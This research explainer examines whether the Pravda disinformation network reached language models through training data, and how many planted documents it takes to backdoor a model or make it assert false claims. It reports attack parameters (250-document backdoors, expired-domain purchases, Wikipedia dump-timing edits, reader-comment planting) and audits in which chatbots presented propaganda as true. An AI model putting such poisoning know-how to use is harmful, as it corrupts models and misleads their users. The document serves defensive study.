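An open model with searchable training data would make a test possible. Researchers could collect pairs of contradictory claims, one from a widely read page and the other from a page with few readers, and match them for writing style, quality score and number of surviving copies. They would also have to count paraphrases on other sites, which is the hardest part because popular claims attract more discussion. If audience made no further difference, the model should side with the widely read page in about half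 of the pairs. Detecting a true rate of 55%, with the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, would take

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 780 pairs.

The researchers could then repeat the test without matching for paraphrases. If the widely read pages won more often this time, their advantage would come from other people restating their claims.

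## Did the Pravda network's websites reach models through training data?

Some of the Pravda network's pages have reached Common Crawl, but nobody has shown that a model learned a claim from them. Chatbots do repeat the network's claims, mainly when people ask about obscure subjects, and in the clearest cases the chatbot looked up pages while answering. To influence a model through training, a page has to be published, crawled and kept after filtering, and the model has to learn its claims and assert them. There is good evidence that the network's pages are published and crawled, but little evidence on whether they survive filtering. Researchers have barely tested whether models learn the claims, or assert them because of training.

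### What the network publishes

The Pravda network is a group of Russian websites that republish other people's text in bulk. The Finnish company CheckFirst tracks the network, and according to Nelly P. (2026), in *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset*, the sites produce nothing original. They copy Russian state media, official websites and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels. In February 2024 the French agency VIGINUM published a report on the network, which it called Portal Kombat, and traced the sites to TigerWeb, a technology firm in Russian-occupied Crimea. The European Union sanctioned TigerWeb in July 2025, but the sites kept publishing.

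By 28 October 2026, CheckFirst had collected 15,046,455 articles from 88 websites in 47 languages. The English site had 2.4 million, and the network was adding about 18,000 a day. The number of distinct stories is probably much smaller, because the network relies heavily on machine translation and can publish one Telegram post in many languages.

Counts for the early years disagree. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* gives 3.6 million articles for 2024. CheckFirst's figures, which exclude likely duplicates, imply only about 3 million from June 2023 to the end of 2024. By CheckFirst's count, about 80% of the articles date from 2025 or 2026, so most of them cannot be in the training data of models trained before 2025.

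Few people visit the sites. The Decoder reports that most of them get fewer than 1,000 visitors a month, but a caption in the same article gives fewer than 1,000 a day for one site. The network publishes 18,000 articles a day, or about 6,000 a month for the average site. That would mean at most one visitor for every six articles by the monthly figure, or five visitors per article by the daily one. Traffic estimates are unreliable for sites this small, but by either figure most of the articles have few readers.

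### Are the sites meant for AI systems?

Several organisations think the Pravda network's websites reached models through training data. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, warned that the network was probably flooding training data. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group at the American think tank the Atlantic Council, concludes that the network almost certainly aims to shape models' answers. The main evidence is that the sites publish a huge amount but have few readers. They also publish sitemaps for crawlers.

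These facts are also consistent with other aims. Any publisher that wants traffic from search engines provides a sitemap. The EU has banned several Russian state outlets since 2022, and copies on other domains help their reports get around the ban. A contractor that has to show its client high output might keep publishing pages that nobody reads. In earlier work, DFRLab traced the network's oldest sites to 2014, long before chatbots were popular, though the network's operators may have changed their aims since.

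The Decoder also quotes John Mark Dougan, an American in Moscow. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, has linked him to Russian disinformation. Dougan told a conference that more diverse information has more influence on the training of future AI. This shows the idea was circulating in Moscow, but the article doesn't connect Dougan to TigerWeb.

Leaked papers from another Russian organisation, the Social Design Agency, are more explicit. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026), a Bloomberg News story, describes 73 files dating from May 2023 to April 2026. The files include plans, called Project 2026, for reference sites, media outlets and fake think tanks to influence both people and chatbots. According to one planning paper, a project aimed at Germany had already created 200,000 web pages. Its targets included editing 100 articles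 a month for search engines and using edited articles to "train" six AI platforms a month.

The files are probably genuine. European officials and researchers thought so, and Bloomberg used historical internet records to confirm that 42 websites in the agency's screenshots had existed. But "train" may not mean pretraining. An outside agency can't make six companies retrain their models every month, so the target more likely involved getting articles into search results or feeding them to chatbots in conversation. The agency also wanted human readers, and expected a planned copy of Wikipedia for Armenia to attract 5,000 visitors a day within three months.

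The papers show that one sanctioned Russian contractor set targets for influencing AI systems, but not that TigerWeb had the same targets. It is reasonable to suspect that AI systems are part of the Pravda network's intended audience, but its operators' intentions don't affect whether a given page ends up in a corpus.

### How many pages did Common Crawl collect?

DFRLab searched Common Crawl's index for the English-language Pravda site. It found 37 pages in the entire archive up to November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The number of pages in the site's sitemap grew much faster. If the English site grew at the same pace as the rest of the network, it had published around 1.5 million articles by then, and Common Crawl had collected fewer than 3% of them.

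The increase began in November 2024, and DFRLab suggests that the crawler had started to treat the domain as more valuable. Links from other sites would have that effect because they raise a domain's harmonic centrality, the score Common Crawl uses to rank domains. *Link by link*, from the think tank Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), describes hundreds of web pages that link to the network. Some belong to newspapers and universities, and some link to a Pravda article to refute it. Harmonic centrality does not depend on why one page links to another, so a fact-checker's link could help the network's pages get into the archive.

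The count of 37 may be a little low because DFRLab's charts appear to cover only news-pravda.com, and the network has also published in English at pravda-en.com. Even if all 40,000 pages in the later count had been in one snapshot the size of October 2026's, they would have made up only about 0.002% of it. DFRLab points to research in which as few as 250 documents compromised a model, but those documents taught the model a response to an unusual trigger phrase, which the rest of the web does not contradict.

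Good evidence therefore shows that crawlers collected a modest number of the Pravda network's English pages. The network's share of crawled text could be larger in languages with less text online, but DFRLab has not published counts for those languages.

### A larger count that probably includes ordinary newspapers

In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi, who works on training data for language models, reports far higher numbers. Brandizzi first searched Common Crawl for addresses containing "pravda", then compiled a list of 306 domains from DFRLab and the security company Recorded Future. Out of 29.1 billion documents, the list matched 3,783 from 2013, 879,992 from 2020 and 1,966,501 from 2024.

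Most of these documents probably have nothing to do with the network. Ukrainian and Slovak each account for 34% of them, and Ukraine and Slovakia each have a well-known newspaper called *Pravda*. By CheckFirst's count, the network's largest sites are its English, Spanish, French, German and American editions. English is missing from the analysis because Brandizzi lacked the computing power to include it. Russian disinformation has also targeted the Ukrainian newspaper, *Ukrainska Pravda*. CircleID's *A DNS Investigation of the 32 Doppelganger Websites* lists its address, pravda.com.ua, beside that of a site that imitated it.

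The dates also support this, since the 2020 figure comes from three years before the earliest articles in CheckFirst's collection. The network's older sites might explain some of the Ukrainian text, but they could hardly explain the Slovak text, which makes up a third of the total. Brandizzi's article doesn't list the domains, so readers can't use it to confirm which newspapers are included.

A footnote in the article estimates that only 2.68% of the documents are hardcore propaganda, which would be roughly 53,000 of the 2024 documents if the rate was the same every year. That isn't a safe estimate of the network's size either, because Brandizzi compared each document's embedding with phrases such as "special military operation", and an independent report on the war could score highly for discussing the same subject. In *SWARM*, a collection of 2,183 labelled search results about Russian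 propaganda, Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026) found that smaller language models made this mistake, treating pages about a narrative as pages that supported it.

The same doubt undermines Brandizzi's finding about filtered data. In NVIDIA's Nemotron corpus, the listed domains supplied 30 documents per million in the high-quality part and 2 per million in the low-quality part. Brandizzi worries that filters are missing subtle propaganda, but a good filter should produce this pattern if most of the documents come from professional newspapers. None of these figures is a usable estimate of how much Pravda network text is in training data.

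### Do the pages survive filtering?

No one appears to have published a count of how many of the network's pages remain in training corpora after filtering. A reliable count would not be difficult, because corpora such as FineWeb store each document's address and CheckFirst knows the network's domains.

Some of the network's pages probably survive filtering. Common quality filters score wording, and a fluent translation of a news report can look much like any other news report. Deduplication would remove some untranslated copies of state media articles but would rarely match a translation to its Russian original. The Latvian company Tilde removed the network's domains from the training data for its model, which covers 34 European languages. Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) write in *TildeOpen LLM* that, as far as they know, no developer had filtered out Russian state propaganda in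 this way before. If they are right, other developers have relied on general filters that were not designed to recognise the network.

Removing the network's pages from a corpus would leave much of the same content in it. TASS and RIA Novosti, two Russian state news agencies, are among the sources the network copies most, and crawlers can also collect their reports from the agencies' own sites or other outlets. The network may add more to a corpus when it copies from Telegram, a messaging service, because it turns posts there into ordinary web pages in dozens of languages.

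A claim that a Wikipedia editor took from a Pravda site could enter a corpus through Wikipedia even if the corpus builder had blocked the site. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) counted 1,907 links to the network on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages, but it did not count false statements. Russian-language and Ukrainian-language pages had 1,502 of the links, and many of those on Russian-language pages were in biographies or articles about local politics. Most links led to crimea-news.com, one of the network's oldest sites, rather than to the newer foreign-language editions.

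### What could Llama recite?

DFRLab also tested whether a model had memorised propaganda from the archive. It gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta, the opening of a known article and checked whether the model continued it word for word. A base model suits this test because post-training can hide what a model has memorised. However, this model's training data ends in December 2023, which ruled out a proper test of the Pravda network.

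For comparison, DFRLab used material from Doppelgänger, a Russian operation known for imitating Western news sites, and Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that distribute state media under other names.

| Material | In Common Crawl | What Llama reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| English Pravda pages | 37 by November 2024, about 40,000 a year later | Not tested at scale, as most are too new |
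| An article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, from January 2023 | At least 17 captures in 2023 | Almost the whole text |
| RRN, a Doppelgänger site | Nearly 10,000 pages in 2023 | Nothing |
| Ordinary Glassbridge pages | Empty in the cases checked | Nothing |
| Press releases on Glassbridge sites | Readable text | One release almost word for word, and some companies' contact details |

The RT article repeated a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Llama's nearly exact continuation is strong evidence that the article was in its training data, but the 17 captures may not explain why the model memorised it. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on more than 15 trillion tokens, so 17 copies would be about one per 900 billion tokens. In the Hubble experiments, a much smaller model needed about 140 times that rate, or 16 copies per 100 billion tokens, before it recited Wikipedia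 passages. Very large models memorise text from fewer copies, and other websites had probably reprinted the article. Other sites may also have reprinted the press release from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, since companies issue press releases for that purpose.

DFRLab concludes from the Doppelgänger result that text in Common Crawl doesn't always reach a model. That is true, because developers filter the archive, but the test can't show that the Doppelgänger text didn't reach the model. A model that trained once or twice on each of 10,000 different pages probably couldn't recite any of them. It might still have learned a claim that many of the pages repeated, which a recitation test wouldn't detect.

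The text of Glassbridge's ordinary pages was lost earlier, during the crawl. Those pages load their articles with scripts that the crawler doesn't run, so the archive has none of the text. The press releases on the same sites were in the raw HTML, so the archive has them in full.

These results show that models can memorise state media text, as does the finding that commercial models could complete phrases from Chinese state media. None of this evidence shows that models learned from the Pravda network, which may have had almost no pages in Common Crawl when Meta collected Llama's data. A fair test would need a large base model trained on data from 2025 or later.

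### What do chatbots repeat?

In the best-known test, published in March 2025, NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 33.5% of answers, debunked it in 48.2% and gave no clear answer in the rest. McKenzie Sadeghi, who ran the audit with Isis Blachez, says the network aimed to get models to absorb its claims and repeat them as fact.

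Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, dispute both the size of the problem and its cause. They criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions or its scoring rules, and for using obscure questions designed to get past the chatbots' safeguards. They gave ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 the same 13 prompts, four times each in Britain and four times each in Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

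They attribute the citations to data voids, topics on which so little reliable text exists that unreliable pages dominate. None of the 96 answers to the three prompts about widely debunked claims cited a Pravda site. All 34 citations came from answers to the ten prompts about narrow claims, such as detailed stories, carried only by Pravda sites, about laboratories in Armenia.

Citation rates varied widely between chatbots around the 8% average. Nearly all the citations came from Copilot, so it may have cited the network in about 40% of its 80 answers to the narrow prompts. Gemini seldom or never cited a Pravda site, but it gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim. Its mistakes could have come from other pages, from training or from a tendency to accept the question's premise.

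The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested newer models on questions chosen because mainstream media had hardly covered their topics. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral Large in 71%. These figures include answers that attributed the claim or warned that it was unconfirmed. Claude presented the claim as true in about 20% of all its answers, and Mistral in about 34%.

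| Test | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Decoder, on NewsGuard | 15 false stories from the network | 33.5% of answers repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 prompts, ten on narrow claims | 5% supported the claim |
| GDI | Data voids only | 70–71% repeated the claim, and 20–34% presented it as true |

The rates differ largely because the teams chose their questions and counted repetition in different ways. None of them describes ordinary use, because most people don't ask about obscure Russian claims. GDI's test also covered Kremlin-aligned sites in general, including TASS and RT, so its results are not specific to the Pravda network.

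Data voids and deliberate manipulation can both be part of the explanation. Alyukov's team argues that an operation aimed at data voids would concentrate on obscure subjects, whereas the Pravda network translates whatever its sources publish. But a network that publishes 18,000 articles a day will fill many of these voids without targeting them. Riddle, a site about Russian affairs, also considers the two sets of findings compatible.

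### Why does a citation point to retrieval?

A chatbot with web search finds pages, adds their text to the prompt and links to them in its answer. Pretraining doesn't produce such links, because builders usually store a page's address separately from the text that the model trains on. A chatbot that gives a working link to a Pravda article therefore probably looked the article up, but the link doesn't show whether the article was also in the training data.

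GDI asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, a claim it considers false. Claude attributed the claim to Russian state media reports from 19 July 2026. Mistral gave a different answer each of the eight times GDI asked, ranging from saying there was no evidence of the capture to stating flatly that it had happened. In one answer, it said Russia controlled the village "as of August 2026". Developers normally need months to train and release a model, so neither model is likely to have learned the claim in pretraining.

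An answer without a link doesn't prove that the model learned the claim in training either, because GDI found that Claude searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations. When GDI blocked 191 sites from Claude's searches, those sites appeared in the search results for 1 of 34 answers, down from 30. The number of answers that agreed with the claim barely changed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. Claude may have still agreed because of its training, or because it found the same story on sites GDI hadn't blocked, and 34 answers are too few to tell.

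People use the popular term "LLM grooming" for both routes. The American Sunlight Project applies it to training data, while Sadeghi's definition covers whatever AI systems "retrieve and synthesize". Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, connects it with data voids. So people sometimes use evidence about one route to support a claim about the other. Bergmanis's team, for example, cites NewsGuard's chatbot results as a reason to filter training data. Alyukov's team treats the scarcity of Pravda citations as evidence against grooming in general, even though text learned in training wouldn't produce citations.

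The network's machine translations could allow a direct test of whether a model trained on its pages. Many of these translations probably appear nowhere else, even when the original Russian report is on hundreds of sites. Researchers could take an open base model whose training data ends in mid-2026 and measure, without web search, how well it predicts translations published before and after that date. They would repeat the test on a model with an earlier cutoff, in case the older articles are simply easier to predict. If only the newer model did better on articles published between the two cutoffs than on later ones, it had probably trained on the network's pages.

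To show that those pages change what a model asserts, researchers would need to train two models on datasets that differ only in whether they include the network's domains. Tilde has trained only the model without them and has not yet tested it for Russian propaganda.

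## How many planted documents does it take to change a model?

About 250 documents are enough to plant a simple backdoor in a model with up to 13 billion parameters, and in experiments so far the number has hardly changed as models and their training data grew. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. Nobody has found a comparable number for making a model assert a false claim. General damage, where a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text, seems to depend on the planted share of the data rather than on the number of planted documents.

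Results for one of these aims don't carry over to the others, because the amount of text competing with the planted documents differs. If a trigger phrase appears nowhere else on the web, no other page trains the model to respond to it differently. A false claim about how often to descale an espresso machine competes with every page that gives the right interval. Text planted to damage a model in general competes with the whole corpus.

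### Early work measured percentages

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models with 0.6 to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which they had planted. Three of their attacks were backdoors, in which a trigger made the model write gibberish, repeat its private prompt or obey harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and made the model prefer a chosen answer when comparing things, such as two printers. All except the harmful-request backdoor still had a measurable effect after post-training.

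The gibberish backdoor was the strongest, working on up to 100% of prompts that contained the trigger. It was also the only one the team tested at lower shares of the training data. It worked about as well at 0.01% and still had a clear effect at 0.001%, or a million tokens.

All of Zhang's models trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment couldn't show whether the share or the number of planted documents made the difference. If the share matters, large models would be hard to poison, because 0.1% of a 15-trillion-token corpus is 15 billion tokens, enough to fill millions of pages.

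### The 250-document result

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, separated the effect of the number of planted documents from that of their share of the training text by giving bigger models more text but the same number of planted documents. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently. The smallest trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual text, which made eight combinations of model size and data. They trained each combination with 100, 250 or 500 planted documents and repeated each setup with three random seeds, for 72 models in all.

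Each planted document opened with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. To test a model, the team gave it new openings with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of its output. When the trigger raised perplexity by 50, the output was noticeably gibberish. With 250 planted documents, models of every size ended with an increase above 200, but with 100 the attack failed at every size.

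The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. The result was the same for both, even though the share was more than 20 times smaller for the larger model. Models of different sizes also learned the backdoor at about the same stage of training, after a similar number of planted documents.

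### Order, density and forgetting

The team ran tests that needed less compute on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, by resuming its pretraining from saved checkpoints. In these tests, the trigger made the model switch from English to German. The share of planted texts ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but success again depended mainly on how many of them the model had processed.

A model trains in batches, adjusting its parameters after each one. The attack needed more planted texts when each batch contained more of them. Souly and colleagues suspect this is because a model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour. When batches consisted entirely of planted text, the backdoor was strong after four batches of 1,024 texts, or about 4,100 texts in total, so 250 is not a constant even for simple backdoors. Planted web pages would normally be scattered through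 the corpus, which is closer to the main experiment than to this test.

The timing of the planted batches hardly mattered in pretraining. The team inserted them after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of Pythia's 143,000 batches, holding the size of each adjustment constant, and the model learned the backdoor equally fast each time.

Fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on a finished model, showed the same weak dependence on clean data. In one set of runs on GPT-3.5, the team fitted the success rate with

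success = (2/n)^(0.9^β),

where n is the total number of examples and β the number of planted ones. For 80% success, the formula gives 32 planted examples when n is 1,000 and 37 when n is 100,000. The actual runs needed more, between 50 and 90, but the range was the same for all three dataset sizes. Order mattered more here than in pretraining. When the team put all the planted examples at the beginning, later clean examples mostly wiped out the effect.

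Further training on clean data also weakened the backdoor in Pythia, though slowly. How quickly it weakened depended on how the team had arranged the planted texts, but the team could not explain the pattern from three cases. Training the model to answer German questions in English brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero, but a developer who doesn't know about a backdoor can't train against it so directly.

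The main 250-document result is for base models. Souly's team did not test whether those backdoors survive realistic post-training. Zhang's gibberish attack did survive post-training, but it used at least a million tokens. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used 2,500 documents to plant a more complex backdoor. After full post-training, they found traces of it on only 1.4% of test prompts, in a single run of a 4-billion-parameter model.

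### Why a count can matter more than a percentage

The trigger appears only in the planted documents, so adding more ordinary text doesn't contradict what the model learned from them. It only gives the model more time to forget. Bigger models also learn more from each example, which offsets some of the forgetting.

A rough calculation shows when this works. Suppose each planted document strengthens the backdoor by an amount g, and the model keeps a fraction r of its accumulated strength until the next one. After N documents the strength is

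g × (1 − rᴺ) / (1 − r).

If r is 0.999, 250 documents add up to 221g, close to the 250g they would reach with no forgetting. If r is 0.99, they reach 92g. If r is 0.9, they reach only 10g, and adding more documents at the same spacing makes almost no difference. So the number of documents mainly determines the total effect only when the model forgets little between one planted document and the next.

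A fixed number of planted documents is spread more thinly in a larger corpus. In the 13-billion-parameter runs, 250 documents meant one per billion tokens. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, it would be one per 60 billion. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) found that each exposure to an invented fact raised the probability the model gave it, but that this increase then faded. They argue that a model never learns a fact if its appearances are too far apart. A fixed number of documents could therefore stop working once the corpus is large enough, although a very rare trigger may fade more slowly than an ordinary fact.

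The Hubble experiments are another reason for caution. The same number of copies had less effect in a larger corpus, although the experiments tested ordinary passages and didn't enlarge the model along with the corpus. Souly's team found no such dilution over a fourfold range of data, but never trained on more than about 40 tokens per parameter. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens gets nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, and nobody has published a test of 250 documents in a model trained at that ratio.

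### General damage follows the share

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied damage without any trigger. They trained pairs of language models that differed only in whether a share ε of the training tokens was corrupted, then compared their perplexity on clean text:

Δ = (perplexity of poisoned model / perplexity of clean model) − 1.

The damage Δ roughly followed a power law in the planted share ε, Δ ≈ Cεᵃ, where C is a constant and the exponent a was usually not a whole number. This exponent is surprising because a smooth mathematical model of training predicts a = 2. When a language model trained on clean data has reached its best settings, its error is at a minimum, and a small change in the settings raises the error in proportion to the square of the change's size. If that change is proportional to ε, doubling the planted share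 should quadruple the damage.

To explain other exponents, the team built an exactly solvable model, a linear regression with P features and D examples, each of which carries information about one feature. The chance that a clean example's size exceeds t is t^(−q), so extreme examples are more common when q is smaller. Planted examples have wrong labels. Before fitting, the method caps each example's influence at τ. A higher cap keeps more information from rare, large examples but lets planted ones do more harm. The best cap balances these effects, and the remaining damage depends on how much clean data there is for each feature.

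If P and D grow together, each feature has only a few clean examples, and a single planted one can spoil its estimate. The error is then roughly

Kτ^(−q) + Cετ²,

where K and C are constants. The best cap is proportional to ε^(−1/(q+2)), which gives damage proportional to ε^(q/(q+2)). If every feature has plenty of clean examples, they dilute the planted ones before the error is squared:

(Aτ^(−(q−1)) + Bετ)².

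The best cap now gives damage proportional to ε^(2−2/q). When q is 2, the two exponents are 0.5 and 1.

| Exponent a | Where it applies | Effect of cutting the planted share 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Few clean examples per feature, q = 2 | Damage falls 10-fold |
| 1 | Plenty of clean examples per feature, q = 2 | Damage falls 100-fold |
| 2 | Smooth model of training | Damage falls 10,000-fold |

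In every row, a fixed number of planted documents does less general damage as the corpus grows, because they make up a smaller share of it. This is consistent with the 250-document result. A backdoored model can write normally until the trigger appears, so its perplexity on clean text may hardly change.

The theory is a weaker guide to real language models. Halder and colleagues apply it to them by assuming that limited training time acts as a kind of cap. Their language-model experiments used larger shares than backdoor studies do, and both C and a changed with model size and during training. They say the behaviour at very small shares needs more experiments, so the theory can't yet predict how much general damage 250 documents would do.

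### Can 250 pages make a model believe a falsehood?

In the work behind the 250-document result, Souly's team tested gibberish and language switching in pretraining, and obedience to harmful requests and language switching in fine-tuning, always with a trigger. The team lists the amount of data needed for other behaviours as an open question. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey, goes further than the result supports by presenting the dependence on absolute numbers as a finding about poisoning in general.

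Experiments on claims and preferences have used more text, or concentrated it in a short training run:

| Study | Aim | Planted text | Share of that training run | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger | 250 documents, 420,000 tokens | 0.00016% for the largest model | Worked in base models of every size |
| Zhang and colleagues | Chosen answers to 100 comparisons | 100 million tokens | 0.1% | Preferences shifted, even after post-training |
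| Slocum and colleagues | One false claim | 2,000 to 10,000 documents, 1 to 5 million tokens | About half of the documents | Models typically began to assert the claim |
| Tian and Rizoiu | A false story about bushfires | 100 passages | 1.76% | 15 of 36 answers repeated the story |

Zhang's 0.1% covered 50 pairs of products and 50 factual comparisons, such as whether the Yangtze is longer than the Nile. If the team divided the text evenly, each comparison had about a million tokens, close to the amount in Slocum's experiments and more than twice that in the 250-document attack. The test was also easier than Slocum's, because the model only had to assign a higher probability to the planted answer than to the alternative.

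Medical misinformation can also affect a model when it makes up a small share of the training data. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) summarises a *Nature Medicine* study in which Alber and colleagues put false medical information into a popular training dataset. They found harm with as little as 0.001% of tokens replaced. Reviewers with clinical expertise judged whether each passage was harmful without knowing which model had written it. The study measured how often a model produced harmful medical text, so it doesn't show how many documents it takes to establish one particular claim. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) also reports a shift at 0.001%, in a smaller experiment on preferences.

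The number of documents needed also depends on what counts as a change. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) further trained eight models on 1,000 statements of each false fact, such as that Berlin is the capital of France. When asked directly, the models rated the false capital above the true one 95.8% to 100% of the time. The researchers then had each model answer yes-or-no questions about groups of cities, and used a fixed rule to pick the capital from eight candidates based on the answers. This method picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did after matched training on true statements.

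The bushfire experiment used Facebook posts claiming that Australian police had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police said 183 people had faced legal action, 24 of them charged over deliberately lit fires. Fifteen of 36 answers from a model trained on the posts included the claim of arson arrests, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Only seven of the 15 gave the number 183. In a follow-up, training on passages that paired the correct number with the words "arrests for arson" still taught the false story, so checking a model only for the false number would miss much of the effect.

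The number of pages planted to spread a false claim should probably be compared with the amount of other text on the same subject, not with the whole corpus. *Layer of Truth* (2025) reports that models undergoing further training gave false answers more often as the share of false text rose, and did so more than 55% of the time when at least 90% of the text was false. Adding 250 false pages to 5,000 that give the right descaling interval would make about 5% of the text on that subject false, but adding them to the only 12 pages that mention what a village council decided in March would make 95% of it false. So 250 pages might well be enough for an obscure claim, but nobody has shown this in a large model trained from scratch.

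### Does copying one text 250 times have the same effect?

Nobody appears to have compared 250 different planted texts with one text mirrored 250 times. The planted documents in Souly's main experiment shared only the trigger. That variety probably helps a backdoor work on new prompts, because the trigger is the only reliable sign that gibberish will follow. With 250 identical copies, a model could learn to continue that one document and ignore the trigger. Deduplication also removes exact copies much more easily than varied texts.

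Chang and colleagues ran the closest test, using facts rather than backdoors. They resumed the pretraining of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model and inserted passages about invented people, places and events ten times, 100 training steps apart. Some passages were repeated word for word and others were paraphrased. Exact copies initially raised the probability of the facts more than paraphrases did, even when the test used different wording, but the model then forgot the copied facts faster. By step 2,000, the gains were similar. Ten repeats over a short stretch of training may not predict the effect of 250 spread over a whole run.

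Backdoor studies provide indirect evidence. *Winter Soldier* (2025) reports planting hidden responses in a 360-million-parameter model with 32 texts for each response, duplicated until they made up 0.003% of the data. Copied texts can therefore plant a behaviour in a small model, at least when several different texts are copied. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) reports that, in fine-tuning, varied sets of planted examples worked better than redundant ones.

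A direct comparison of copied and distinct documents would be practical at the smallest model size Souly's team used, which needs only 12 billion training tokens. Researchers could train one model on 250 different texts, another on 25 texts with ten copies each, and a third on one text with 250 copies, keeping the total length and spacing the same. They would need to test each model on new prompts, since a model that had only memorised the planted document could still pass a test containing its opening words. Repeating the experiment with an invented fact instead of a backdoor would show whether copying affects the two differently.

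## How much planted text survives filtering, and what would stop it?

Filtering removes most planted text, but the best available estimate is that about 4% of comments planted on ordinary web pages would reach a training corpus. Researchers have tested few of the many defences they have proposed. Rewriting a corpus with a language model removes most triggers but leaves most false claims. Post-training weakens planted preferences, though the two studies that measured this disagree about how much.

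### Expired domains and timed edits

Early poisoning research mostly assumed that an attacker could get material into a dataset. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described two realistic ways to do so. The first works on datasets that list web addresses instead of storing the content, which are mostly image collections. Each user downloads the files from those addresses, so anyone who buys an expired domain on the list can supply different files. In 2023, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned images, for $60 a year. Carlini's team bought some of these domains, returned only error messages, and counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. The team found no sign that anyone had used the method.

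Six datasets now publish a hash of each image, and the most popular download program has an option to reject any file whose hash has changed. This check works well but discards a lot of good data. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Most of the changes were probably harmless, such as resizing.

Common Crawl stores the pages themselves, so a domain's new owner can't alter old captures. But hashes can't show whether a new capture has been tampered with, because web pages change all the time and there is no trusted version to compare it with. The new owner also inherits the domain's incoming links, which probably keep its place in the crawler's ranking.

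The second method uses Wikipedia. Editors revert most vandalism quickly, but Wikipedia publishes copies of the encyclopedia on a known schedule, and a bad edit made just before a page is copied stays in the published copy. Without editing anything, Carlini's team estimated that an attacker could get false text into 6.5% of English articles in one copy. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. These estimates don't account for account blocks and limits on editing speed, which would make a real attack much smaller.

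The team proposed copying articles in random order over 24 hours, which it calculated would protect 89.5% of them. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each copy for a day and apply any corrections trusted editors made in the meantime. A five-minute wait would catch 50% of bad edits, and a one-day wait would catch 90%.

It is unclear whether Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, adopted either proposal. A ticket in its Phabricator task tracker, *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), records a decision to publish dumps monthly instead of twice a month. That gives an attacker fewer opportunities but doesn't make the timing less predictable. Another ticket, *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*, describes a new export process, but the main file of article text still comes from the old one. Neither ticket mentions poisoning.

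Developers can also screen edits themselves. Wikimedia Enterprise, a data service for companies, supplies a score with each article that estimates how likely editors are to revert the latest change. Relying on these scores could discard harmless edits. In Wikimedia Enterprise's own example, an apparently harmless edit, described as simplifying a table cell, has an estimated 72% risk of being reverted.

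### Planting text in reader comments

Wikipedia is a small part of a modern corpus. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues looked at reader comments, which let outsiders add text to millions of sites they don't own. Their method, HALFLIFE, multiplies the share of pages with comments by the share of comments that survive text extraction and the share of those that survive filtering:

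0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

For the first number, the team scanned 181,857 pages from one Common Crawl snapshot and found comments on 3.4% of them. It then replaced existing comments with planted ones in saved copies of the pages, so no real site was affected. The planted comments were questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, and text extraction kept 71.9% of them.

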